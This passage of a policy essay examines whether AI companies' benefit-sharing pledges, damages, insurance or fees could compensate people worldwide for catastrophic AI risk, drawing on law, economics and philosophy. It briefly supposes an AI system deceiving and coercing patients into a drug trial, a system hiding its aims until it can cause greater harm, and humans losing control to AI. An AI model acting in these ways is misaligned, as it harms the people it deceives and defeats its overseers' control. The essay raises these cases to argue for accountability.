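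AI is unlikely to take the farmer's job soon, but his children may lose opportunities. O'Keefe and colleagues quote an economic analysis that describes a "double whammy" for poor countries. New technology favours skilled work, which weakens those countries' advantage in labour-intensive manufacturing, and global supply chains make it harder for them to compensate with low wages. The farmer's daughter might therefore never get the factory job that would have taken her out of farming, and no unemployment scheme would pay her for a job that was never created.

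Even a generous donor might struggle to reach this family. Anthropic notes that only 52% of the world's people have any social protection, and that many countries' delivery systems could not cope with a sudden shock.

The 80-year-old has no job to lose. Anthropic calls its accounts universal, but the expansion it describes extends only to working-age adults, so she would be too old for one. An account that needs decades to grow would be little use to her anyway, and she could easily die before a wealth fund made its first payment, so the surest way to repay her would be to pay her now.

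An early launch might still suit her, since she has few years to lose. But Bostrom and colleagues say the arrival of superintelligence might bring a brief period of extra danger, so someone who cares mostly about the near future might want the launch delayed until she is about to die anyway. So whether an early launch is good for the 80-year-old depends partly on how much she values living to 100 compared with living to 81.

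### Cheaper goods and better medicine

An AI company could answer that people don't need these pledges and funds to benefit from AI. Most people who benefited from electric light or antibiotics never received a dividend from the companies that sold them. They benefited because light became cheap and infections became curable.

The American economist William Nordhaus has estimated how large such benefits are. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he concludes that the profits firms make from their own innovations are a tiny fraction of what technological progress is worth to society. In an earlier version of the study, he put the fraction at about 2.2% for American businesses between 1948 and 2001, which means that everyone else gained about $44 for every dollar innovators kept.

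If AI follows this pattern and Anthropic's owners keep only 2.2% of the value its AI creates, the roughly 20% of its shares promised to public benefit would be worth about 0.4% of that value. The farmer in Malawi would then have much more to gain from cheap fertiliser and a better malaria drug than from anything Anthropic gives away.

The 2.2% is an average for a whole economy over half a century, though, and AI may be different. O'Keefe and colleagues think a few firms could come to dominate the industry worldwide, which would let them keep their prices high. In their example of a windfall, a company makes $5 trillion in 2060. If that were only 2.2% of the value it created, the total would be about $227 trillion, in a world economy of $268 trillion. It is much more likely that the company would have kept a larger share.

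Pledges and low prices are therefore useful in different circumstances. Competition among many companies would benefit customers a great deal but leave little profit to give away, whereas if one company dominates, customers gain less and a pledge could be worth trillions of dollars. It is too early to know which will happen. For Siddarth and Zaremba, a central research question is whether AI's value will go to workers, consumers, governments, firms or owners of capital.

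### Who has access to AI

Nordhaus's estimate compares innovators with everybody else, so it does not show how the other 98% is split between a software engineer in Ohio and a farmer in Malawi. People have to be able to use AI to benefit from it directly, and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025. OpenAI's policy paper, as The Decoder reports, compares spreading access to AI with the campaigns to spread literacy and bring electricity to remote places. Those campaigns needed a lot of public money and deliberate effort, so the comparison suggests that selling AI will not be enough to get it to everyone.

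Governments can also take access away. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The farmer has no vote in the country that issues such an order.

People who never use AI may still benefit from what it discovers, but they may have to wait. Combination therapy transformed the treatment of HIV in rich countries starting in 1996. It cost more than $10,000 a year per patient until 2001, when an Indian manufacturer offered a version for about $350. Millions of Africans died of AIDS in the years between. An AI-designed drug could reach poor countries much faster, but only if somebody makes it cheaply and delivers it there.

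### Whether a sale can repay a debt

Suppose a pharmacist sells a man antibiotics that save his life, and a month later she backs into his car. The antibiotics were worth far more to him than the car, but she still has to pay for the damage, because he had already paid for the antibiotics and she sold them on the same terms to customers whose cars she never hit.

An AI company might object that the comparison is unfair, because hitting the car did nothing to produce the antibiotics, whereas nobody can build powerful AI without some risk. This is a good objection, because Nozick's test counts any benefits that come from the act itself.

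Cheaper goods and medicine can therefore reduce, within limits, what a company owes somebody for risk. Suppose the company owes the farmer $10,000, and its AI discovers a malaria drug that is worth $3,000 to him and costs him $50. The company could fairly deduct the difference and owe him $7,050. It should deduct nothing if a safer AI would have found the same drug just as soon. And if his neighbour can't get the drug, the company still owes her the full $10,000, however much the drug has helped other people.

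## When nobody is left to pay

The farmer in Malawi can collect what a company owes him only if he is alive and the company still has money. Most of the pledges depend on profits or share prices, so what they pay depends on how AI turns out:

| How AI turns out | Has the feared harm happened? | What a pledge based on profits pays | Who could still claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI goes well and the company grows very rich | No | A great deal | Everyone |
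| AI goes well but competition wipes out the profits | No | Little or nothing | Everyone |
| A catastrophe kills millions of people | Yes | Probably little, because the company may be bankrupt | Survivors, including relatives of the dead |
| People permanently lose control to AI | Yes | Nothing anyone can rely on | Everyone, if the courts still work |
| Humanity dies out | Yes | Nothing | Nobody |

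Like the girl's share in the benefits, a pledge of this kind pays most when the harm has not happened, so it is a poor remedy for the harm itself.

Compensating people after a catastrophe requires someone to pay, someone to receive the payment, and something that can make up for what was lost. Extinction removes all three. A lesser catastrophe may leave survivors, but there may be nobody able to pay them or nothing that could make up for what they lost.

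### Replacing a loss or offering something else

In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin distinguishes two ways to make up for a loss. Means-replacing compensation gives a person another way to pursue the same ends, as an artificial leg does for someone who has lost a leg. Ends-displacing compensation gives her something different that leaves her as well off overall as she was before, such as a Mediterranean cruise after a bereavement.

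Governments mostly try to replace means, for example by building wheelchair ramps and providing talking books for the blind. As Goodin notes, a monogamous society does not compensate a man for blindness by letting him marry two wives, even if he would be happier overall.

Goodin thinks only means-replacing compensation can make an otherwise wrongful policy legitimate. A government that offers people anything else pushes them out of the lives they chose and into different ones without their agreement. When a commission planning a third London airport asked residents what price would make up for having to move, 8% said no price would. They would presumably have admitted that £5 million would make them better off in some sense, but it could not replace the friends they would lose.

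People do sell irreplaceable things, as painters sell their paintings. Goodin objects to forcing the trade on them. So a worker who accepts extra pay for a dangerous job is in a different position from the farmer, who has not agreed to any trade.

Money can replace a worker's lost wages fairly directly, since she can spend it on the same rent and food, but it cannot replace a life. For people who outlive their families, any payment is like the cruise. *The Irreplaceability of Place* considers the loss that whole communities share when small island states lose their homeland, and concludes that neither of Goodin's kinds of compensation works there. Survivors of a global catastrophe might have lost both their homeland and most of the people they knew.

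### What the law pays for a death

Courts face a small version of this problem whenever a careless driver kills a pedestrian. Under the old English common law, the victim's claim ended when she died. Keating describes two kinds of statute that changed this in *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts*. Survival statutes let her estate pursue the claims she had before she died. Death statutes, which American states modelled on an English act of 1846, let close relatives claim for their own losses, originally the money she would have provided. But in most American states, nobody can recover damages for the value her life had to her.

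Suppose a woman is killed who would have given her husband and son $30,000 a year for 20 years. Ignoring interest, they might claim $600,000 for lost support. If she had supported nobody, that claim would be zero, though she would have lost just as much. Killing someone can therefore cost less than injuring her. Keating cites average jury awards in New York City between 1984 and 1993 of over $1 million for wrongful death and over $3 million for damage short of death.

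If the husband and son die in the same accident, nobody who depended on her is left, and the $600,000 claim disappears. A company's bill for wrongful death could therefore rise with the number of victims at first, then fall as the catastrophe killed the relatives who would have sued, and it would be zero if humanity went extinct.

### The dead and the never-born

A debt might exist even if nobody can collect it. Suppose a man promises his dying sister he will look after her dog, then abandons it after the funeral. Many people would say he has wronged her as well as the dog, though she will never know. If they are right, a company could owe something to the people its product had killed. The opposing argument, which goes back to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, is that death has not harmed a person while she is alive, and once she is dead, she no longer exists to suffer any loss.

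The brother can at least go and find the dog. After extinction, the company could not make even that sort of amends.

It is even harder to say whether a company could owe anything to people it prevented from ever existing. Most people think a couple should not conceive a child who would live only in agony, because of what the child would suffer. If a possible child's misery counts against creating her, it seems arbitrary to give a possible child's happiness no weight. But if people who never exist could have claims, every couple who stopped at two children might owe something to the third they never had.

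No payment could settle a claim held by people who are never born, whichever side is right about whether they have one. If they do, their claim is that nobody should cause the catastrophe.

### Catastrophes with survivors

A catastrophe that killed a million people would leave billions of survivors, including many relatives with legal claims. But the American law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, points out that the damages would bankrupt the company responsible and exceed any plausible insurance policy. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he puts the largest current policies at around $10 billion. At $10 million per life, such a policy would cover 1,000 deaths. Damages for a million deaths would be $10 trillion, nearly 12 times investors' valuation of OpenAI in March 2026.

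Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, expect that a severe AI disaster would send AI companies' share prices down sharply. They raise this as a problem for investors, but it would also reduce the value of the pledges. The OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund and Anthropic's founders all hold their promised wealth mainly as shares in the company that might cause the disaster. If OpenAI's share price fell by 90%, the Foundation's $167 billion would shrink to about $17 billion, enough to cover 1,700 deaths at the same amount per death. The Foundation has also not promised to spend that money on victims.

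If people permanently lost control to AI, everyone might survive and the company's data centres might be busier than ever, but shareholders might still not get paid. A share is useful to its owner only while courts and officials will enforce her rights. If AI systems controlled those institutions, she would have to hope that the systems kept respecting human property.

They might do so, and people might even live in great comfort. In Goodin's terms, that comfort would be ends-displacing compensation, because people would have it instead of the power to decide how their societies develop. Replacing what they had lost would mean returning that power, which is impossible if the loss is permanent.

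### Charging for near misses

A company can help the victims of extinction only before it happens. It can pay them for the risk, as the Risk Compensation Principle suggests, but no sum makes up for a large enough risk, and paying may not make it permissible to go ahead. It can also make the catastrophe less likely. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes a legal reform that would give companies a financial reason to do so.

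Weil's example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into joining. The drug makes them ill, and they sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the case reveals that the company released a system whose behaviour it did not control, and a more capable system might have hidden its aims until it could do far more harm. Weil would add punitive damages equal to the expected harm from the catastrophes the company risked.

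*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each injured person's share, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for a court to compensate. The court estimates it from what the company knew, or should have known, when it trained or released the system.
- CP is this person's ordinary damages, and CT is the total harm the company should have expected to cause in cases that courts can compensate.
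- EP measures how closely her kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

Suppose the system carried a one-in-a-million risk of extinction and a one-in-10,000 risk of killing a million people, the probabilities Weil uses in the AXRP interview. At $10 million per life, and counting only the 8.2 billion people now alive, the expected harm is $82 billion from extinction and $1 billion from the smaller catastrophe, so N is $83 billion. Suppose also that the company should have expected the trial to injure 100 patients, and that the trial did injure 100, each of whom suffered $2 million of harm. The system deceived 50 of them (EP = 1) and gave the other 50 the wrong dose through an ordinary error (EP = 0.2), so EA is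 0.6.

| | Deceived patient | Patient given the wrong dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary damages | $2 million | $2 million |
| CP ÷ CT | 1% | 1% |
| EP ÷ EA | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Punitive damages | $1.38 billion | $277 million |

The 100 awards add up to $83 billion, the whole expected cost of the risk. The deceived patients receive more because stopping such deception would do more to prevent a catastrophe than correcting doses would. Weil gives this part of the formula a lot of weight because he worries that companies might otherwise eliminate the warning signs without doing much about the danger.

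American law would have to change first. Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size relative to ordinary damages. In the example, the punitive damages are 415 times the ordinary damages.

The company also has to be able to pay. Weil acknowledges his proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, each case has to cover only a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost. With $10 billion of insurance, a company could then pay for the risk of a $10 trillion disaster, or a million deaths. But extinction would cost $82,000 trillion at the same price per death, so there would have to be 8.2 million near misses for each extinction. In his paper, Weil assumed companies might insure themselves for up to $1 trillion, which would reduce that number to 82,000, though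 even that seems too many to expect.

The awards go to the wrong people if they are meant to compensate for risk. A deceived patient receives $1.38 billion on top of the $2 million that covers her injury, while the farmer, who faced the same risk of extinction, receives nothing. Weil's proposal is therefore mainly a deterrent. He suggests diverting part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, which would also help with prevention.

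But a legislature could turn the deterrent into compensation by dividing the money among everyone at risk. Each person would receive about $10, the value of a one-in-a-million risk of death at $10 million per life. The company would pay no more than before. The farmer would still be paid only after a near miss, so if a dangerous system never caused one, he would get nothing for the risk it imposed on him.

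### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require companies to buy liability insurance before they train or release advanced systems. In February 2026 he was due to speak at Harvard about insurance requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Insurance can pay survivors even if the company that harmed them goes bankrupt. But Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned California's advisers that insurance probably wouldn't work without liability, because it depends on somebody being legally responsible.

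Insurers are already seeking to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests. According to Reti and Weil, insurers lack the records needed to price extreme AI risks, and a single disaster could cost more money than any insurer has.

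Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds instead. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and the AI company pays them a yearly return of perhaps 10% to 14%. If a specified disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes towards paying for the damage. Companies that did better in independent safety assessments would pay a lower return, which would also give them a reason to be careful. Unlike the pledged shares, this money would keep most of its value if AI companies' share prices collapsed.

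But the sums are small. If five companies each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would raise $350 million to $500 million, enough to compensate for 35 to 50 deaths at $10 million each. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which would cover at most 500 deaths.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States has had a scheme to pay for nuclear disasters since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. With a possible 5% surcharge, the total comes to about $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to pay for anything beyond that,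 and the act does not specify where the money would come from.

The scheme has worked well for small accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they did not spend. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* records that people sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

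A large accident could overwhelm the American compensation scheme for nuclear accidents. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The American scheme would cover at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident involving three reactors. Payment could also be slow. Owners need not contribute more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting their full share for a single incident could take more than six years.

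*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests similar arrangements for AI, in which the leading companies would insure one another and, if a catastrophe bankrupted one of them, the rest of the industry would take on its remaining liability. Survivors would still have somebody to claim from. Five companies would have to contribute $3 billion each to match the $15 billion that reactor owners provide before the surcharge. They could probably afford that, but the total would cover only 1,500 deaths, and a disaster that ruined investors' confidence in AI would hurt all five at once.

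*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also favours limiting AI developers' liability for certain catastrophic accidents, though developers would have to pay up to that limit even if they had been careful. Weil thinks a limit like the nuclear one makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. A company that will pay at most $16 billion has no additional financial reason to keep a disaster's death toll to 10,000 rather than a million. Bankruptcy also limits what a company pays, so removing the legal limit would help only up to the amount the company could pay.

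### Spending on safety

People often care more about keeping something irreplaceable than about receiving money after losing it. Goodin borrows an example of a woman who would pay $5,000 for treatment that lowered her risk of breast cancer from 10% to 5%. That implies avoiding the loss of a breast is worth $100,000 to her. Yet she might sensibly insure only her medical bills, since $100,000 would not give her back what she had lost. Similarly, he sees a big difference between paying £100,000 to the widow of a soldier killed by snipers and using that figure to decide whether flak jackets are worth buying.

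Suppose an AI company has $1 billion to spend on the public. Divided equally among everyone in the world, it comes to about 12 cents each. If spending it on safety instead lowered the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.99%, the reduction would be worth $100 to each person, even at the lower price of $1 million per life. At that price, safety research does more for people than cash as long as it lowers the risk by more than about one in 8 million. It is hard to know whether it does, and whether the company would use a safer system as a reason to build a more dangerous one sooner.

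Because damages cannot repair a death, Keating argues that governments should regulate deadly risks directly instead of leaving such decisions to lawsuits or companies. For the same reason, he argues that governments should sometimes require more precautions than a comparison of costs and benefits would justify. Such rules compensate nobody, but unlike a lawsuit, they can take effect before anyone dies.

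A company that reduces a risk it created still owes people compensation for the risk that remains. If a man stores explosives beside a village and later fits a better lock, the villagers are safer but still at risk. After the $1 billion of safety research, the farmer faces a 0.99% risk of death instead of 1%, so the company owes him $9,900 instead of $10,000.

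## Whether paying buys permission

If the company pays the farmer his $9,900, he might keep the money and still want the company to stop. Whether he still has grounds for complaint depends on whether the payment was a fee or a fine. A fee, such as a bridge toll, buys permission to do something, while a fine, such as one for speeding, penalises an act that remains forbidden even to people who can afford to pay.

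People who make benefit-sharing pledges rarely say which they mean. But if a company head argues that the risk is acceptable because the public will be well paid for it, they are treating the pledge as a fee.

### Prices and sanctions

The American law professor Robert Cooter drew much the same distinction in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). He calls a fee a price and a fine a sanction, according to *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary in the magazine *Regulation*.

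Suppose a town charges a factory $10 for each tonne of soot, and the owner decides how many tonnes are worth paying for. If the town instead forbids more than 100 tonnes and fines any excess $50,000, the owner's costs jump at the 101st tonne. Most owners will stay within the limit, and probably would even if the fine were $40,000. A small change in a price therefore affects many people's behaviour, but a small change in a sanction usually matters less than where officials draw the line.

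Cooter recommends prices when officials can measure an activity's harm but don't know how much of the activity is best, and sanctions when they know how people should behave but can't measure the harm in each case. Catastrophic risk seems to suit sanctions better because it is hard to measure. If one expert puts the risk at 0.1% and another at 10%, a price based on the higher estimate will be 100 times as large. Officials don't know exactly how careful an AI company should be either, but they could probably agree on some limits, such as banning the release of any system that has failed the company's own safety tests.

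He also explains how to tell the two apart. A price depends on how much harm an act does, whatever the person was thinking, while a sanction is usually heavier for deliberate or malicious acts. The pledges fit neither description, because the amount paid depends on profits or share prices.

### Asking first, or taking and paying

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes three ways the law can protect what belongs to somebody. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must buy it from the owner at a price she accepts. Under a liability rule, people can take or destroy it without her agreement if they pay an amount set by a public body. An inalienability rule forbids her to sell it. All three can protect the same house. A private buyer needs the owner's consent, a government building a road can take the house for less than she wanted, and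 a sale she makes while drunk is invalid.

Property rules respect the owner's wishes, but bargaining can fail. In one of their examples, 100,000 townspeople would each pay $100, or $10 million in all, for a park on land that belongs to 1,000 people. The owners value their land at $8,000 each, or $8 million in all, so a sale could benefit everybody. But if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000, the town won't get its park. A liability rule solves this problem by letting the town take the land at a set price. Accidents raise a similar problem, because a driver can't negotiate in advance with everyone she might injure.

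Calabresi and Melamed apply their scheme to a factory that pollutes its neighbourhood, which gives four possible rules. Each has a counterpart for AI:

| Who is entitled, and how | The factory | The AI company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The neighbours, under a property rule | It may pollute only if they agree | It may build only if the people exposed agree |
| The neighbours, under a liability rule | It may pollute but must pay damages | It may build but must pay a sum that a public body sets |
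| The polluter, under a property rule | The neighbours must buy it off to stop it | People must buy the company off to stop it |
| The polluter, under a liability rule | The neighbours can stop it but must compensate it | The public can stop the company but must compensate it |

An AI company that imposes a risk without asking, and pledges to share the benefits, treats people's safety as if only a liability rule protected it. The farmer gets money, or a promise of money, but no veto. But he is worse off than under a real liability rule, because the company decides what his safety is worth, while the landowners get a valuation from someone who is supposed to be impartial.

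(Current law is often closer to the third row. A company whose system endangers people without injuring them generally owes them nothing, although a legislature could change this without buying anyone off.)

Calabresi and Melamed also explain why the law punishes a thief as well as making him pay for what he stole. He knew what he wanted and who owned it, so he could have asked. If he owed only the value of the goods, he could turn any property rule into a liability rule whenever he liked. An AI company also knows in advance that it will endanger everybody, but it can't negotiate with eight billion people. That difficulty supports the collective decision Häggström wants, but it doesn't justify letting the company decide, just as the difficulty of assembling land for a park doesn't entitle a private developer to seize the land.

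There may also be a case for not letting people sell their safety at all. One reason Calabresi and Melamed give for restricting sales of the right to clean air is that people today might tolerate pollution that does irreversible damage to later generations. Similarly, every living person might accept money for the risk of permanently losing control to AI, but their descendants would not have agreed to the deal.

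### Why Nozick would forbid some acts and allow others

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks why anyone should forbid a violation of rights if the violator fully compensates the victim.

Part of his answer is about fear. Suppose the law allowed people to break a stranger's arm as long as they fully compensated him. Many people would be afraid to go out, even knowing they would be paid. An attacker could compensate the man whose arm he broke, but not everyone else who was afraid of being next. Their fear comes from living under a rule that permits such attacks, so no single attacker is responsible for it and nobody compensates them for it. Several companies likewise contribute to the fear of an AI catastrophe, and a company that paid only people its own systems had injured would leave that fear uncompensated.

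Nozick also objects to how the gains would be divided. Full compensation leaves the victim as well off as before, so the violator keeps the rest of the gain. This is like making every seller accept the lowest price she would agree to. Suppose a new AI model would earn a company $100 billion, and the people it endangers would accept the risk for a total of $40 billion. If the company pays them $40 billion, it keeps the remaining $60 billion. If it had needed their agreement, they might have bargained for half of that surplus and received $70 billion.

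A further objection is that a system which permits any violation in return for payment "embodies the use of persons as means". Under such a system, people know that others may upset their plans at any time, and payment does not give them back a say in whether this happens.

But Nozick would not forbid every act that violates somebody's rights without consent. Some useful acts affect people whom nobody can identify or reach in time, and some violations are accidents, so a complete ban would make people afraid to do anything that might go wrong. He is inclined to allow an act with compensation if people would not generally fear it and if getting agreement beforehand would cost more than paying afterwards, though he admits he has found no precise principle. AI companies can say that asking everybody would be extremely expensive, but some people do fear what might happen. The division of the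 gains also matters more the larger the companies' expected profits are.

Nozick thinks that people who forbid a risky activity sometimes owe compensation too, much as in the fourth row of the table. If the public stops a man with epilepsy from driving, it should help pay for other transport, because driving is a normal part of life and he might never have hurt anyone. Nozick would pay nothing to someone who is legally barred from playing Russian roulette on other people. Training the world's most powerful AI is not a normal part of anybody's life, so his argument gives AI companies little basis to demand compensation if a government stops them.

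### A price for doing as one likes

Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, examines what theories of natural rights imply about pollution and risk. As Hayenhjelm quotes him, he objects that under Nozick's approach compensation is "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends". The person at risk was entitled to decide certain matters for himself, and compensating him does not change the fact that someone else decided them.

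Hayenhjelm adds the example of a bully who routinely violates another person's rights and fully compensates him every time. By Nozick's test, the victim is no worse off after the twentieth incident than before the first. Yet the bully has no respect for the victim's rights and treats them as something he can buy without asking. She compares this to the Bullingdon Club, an Oxford student dining club with a reputation for wrecking restaurants and paying generously for the damage.

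An AI company that attached a payment to each new and riskier model would be acting rather like the bully, unless it had another justification for releasing the models. Hayenhjelm considers whether a payment could show that the wrongdoer does not intend to repeat the act, for instance because it is so large that he could never afford it again. If he sets a price that is low relative to his wealth, he in effect permits himself to do it again. Anthropic's founders would still own shares worth about $28 billion at the offer price after giving away 80%, and their company would still be building AI. But Hayenhjelm thinks requiring such large payments is impractical for governments and large firms, which may wrong many people and need money to prevent the next mistake.

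### A ship in a storm

The law does sometimes let people take something without permission and pay for it. The best-known case, like Feinberg's, involves a storm. In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota. By the time the crew had finished, the wind was too strong to get a tug, and leaving would have been reckless. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore out or broke. The waves repeatedly threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage to the dock.

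In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the crew had acted prudently, but it made the ship's owner pay for the damage because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. Two judges dissented because they thought anyone who runs a business letting ships tie up at a dock accepts the risk of storms.

Lawyers and philosophers still disagree about what the $500 was for. Some think the shipowner had good reason to infringe the dock owner's rights but owed compensation for it, as Feinberg says of the hiker. Others think he wronged nobody, but had to pay for the benefit of using up part of the dock to protect his valuable ship, as he would for any other service.

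The disagreement matters if the gamble fails. Suppose the ship had sunk at the dock anyway. If the payment is compensation for infringing rights, the shipowner still owes $500. If it is payment for a benefit, he may owe nothing, because he ended up with no ship. A pledge to share profits works like payment for a benefit, since a company that endangers everyone and earns nothing pays nothing. Anyone who thinks the company has infringed people's rights should want it to pay even if it earns nothing.

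Whichever account is right, the crew could stay because of the storm, not because of the payment. Two years earlier, in *Ploof v. Putnam*, Vermont's highest court had allowed a family to sue an island's owner whose employee untied their boat from his dock during a storm. On a calm day, offering $500 would not have entitled the captain of the *Reynolds* to stay against the dock owner's wishes. An AI company that relies on this case must therefore show that it faces an emergency, and the companies' race with each other is a large part of the emergency they describe.

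### Late parents in Haifa

A payment that does not make an act permissible may still lead people to behave as if it did. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind if a parent came late.

For four weeks, research assistants only counted late arrivals. Six centres, chosen at random, then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, for parents more than ten minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17 the centres dropped the fine without explanation. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week:

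| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled in the centres with the fine and stayed high after it ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. One is that the fine gave parents information. Before the fine, they might have worried that the centre would expel their child if they were late too often. Once it was introduced, they had reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. The other is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Parents who had felt they were imposing on a kind teacher now felt they were buying extra childcare, and they kept thinking of it that way after the centres dropped the fine.

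The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein was sceptical. According to a 2005 post on Econlib, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to speak to the teachers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reported an 18-week follow-up at ten centres, whose managers agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness again rose in the six centres with a fine, and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late to begin with.

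Other evidence suggests that fines can reduce lateness. In later online surveys that asked people to imagine the day-care situation, a fine made them less likely to say they would be late, and they returned to their earlier answers once it ended. Such surveys show what people expect to do, which may differ from what they actually do. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied real fines introduced in January 2013 at the 32 municipal after-school centres of Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris. Late pickups fell by 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. Comparing one year with the next cannot rule out other causes, but Deschamps and Pénin point to three differences from Haifa: parents helped to design the scheme, the town explained how lateness affected staff, and the fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income. As a last resort, the town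 could exclude the child.

A payment seems most likely to be treated as the price of permission if it is small, fixed and the only consequence. Under most benefit-sharing pledges, payment is the only consequence, since they give nobody the power to stop the company from building AI.

It is harder to say how far the Haifa result applies to firms. A company does not feel the embarrassment that a late parent feels in front of a teacher, and its managers may already treat penalties as a business cost, so a payment may have less conscience to displace. But AI companies employ many people who care about safety, and a large charitable fund could make it easier for them to accept a risky release. The explanation about information does not depend on conscience, because if a government responds to a dangerous release with a modest charge, every company learns what it would have to pay for the next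 one.

The closest evidence on organisations comes from Norway, where some hospitals fined the owners of long-term care institutions when patients who were ready to leave stayed in a hospital bed. *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?* studies what happened when changes to two large hospitals' catchment areas moved some care providers from a hospital that imposed fines to one that did not. Delays in discharging those providers' patients fell after the move. But Norwegian care institutions mostly belong to local governments, whose officials may have a stronger sense of public duty than a company's shareholders.

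A pledge could also make companies more careful. In the model by Bova and colleagues, sharing the prize reduces the incentive to race. The Haifa parents had no prize to share, so their behaviour isn't evidence against this.

### When a price helps the people at risk

Charging for risk is often better than the alternatives. The law lets drivers endanger pedestrians if they carry insurance, and it lets reactor owners endanger towns if they pay into a compensation scheme. Requiring everyone's consent first would bring back paralysis, because any one person could block these activities.

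Refusing to put a price on an injury can also leave victims with nothing. In the nineteenth century, an American worker who lost a hand in a machine usually had to prove that his employer was negligent, and many workers failed and received nothing. From about 1910, states began passing laws that made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, while workers generally gave up the right to sue. Many of these laws included an unpleasant price list for body parts, with a fixed number of weeks' pay for a lost hand or eye.

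If AI companies will go ahead anyway, the farmer is better off with $9,900 than without it. Taking the money need not mean that he accepts the risk, any more than taking damages for a broken leg means agreeing to have it broken. This holds only if the payment comes without conditions. A company that asked him to give up his right to sue or protest in return for the money would be trying to buy his permission. He would have little power to negotiate if the company meant to proceed whatever he answered.

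This is a strong argument for making companies pay. But in all these examples, a legislature or court decided that the activity could continue and set what people would receive.

### What would make a fee legitimate

A fee can be part of a real permission only if a public body sets it and somebody with authority can refuse the person who offers to pay. For example, a builder who offers a town money for a new school still needs planning permission. His payment is a legitimate fee if the council has set a charge for new buildings and approves his plans. If he builds without approval, the money is a donation and his building is still illegal.

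The table applies these conditions to the main pledges and some alternatives:

| Arrangement | Who sets the amount | Who can refuse permission under it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A signed Windfall Clause | The company and the distributor | Nobody |
| The OpenAI Foundation's shares | OpenAI, in a deal that two attorneys general reviewed | The Foundation's safety committee, for a particular release |
| The Anthropic founders' 80% | The founders | Nobody |
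| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic's board | Nobody |
| Altman's tax on large companies | The legislature | Nobody |
| Weil's damages with compulsory insurance | Courts and insurers | Insurers, by declining to cover a company |
| The American nuclear scheme | Congress | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by denying a licence |

Only the nuclear scheme meets both conditions. An operator willing to pay into the compensation pool still needs a licence to run a reactor. OpenAI's safety committee can refuse a release, but its members are directors of OpenAI's foundation and do not answer to the public. A tax meets the condition about who sets the amount, but paying it does not give a company permission to endanger anyone.

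The pledges are not fines either. An authority imposes a fine for breaking a rule, but no law forbids what the companies and founders are doing, and they chose their own payments.

A government could supply what is missing. Anthropic's safety framework already recommends giving the US government the power to block dangerous AI systems, and Congress could combine that power with a charge for the remaining risk. The farmer in Malawi has no vote in the United States, so other countries would need a say in the decision as well as a share of the money.

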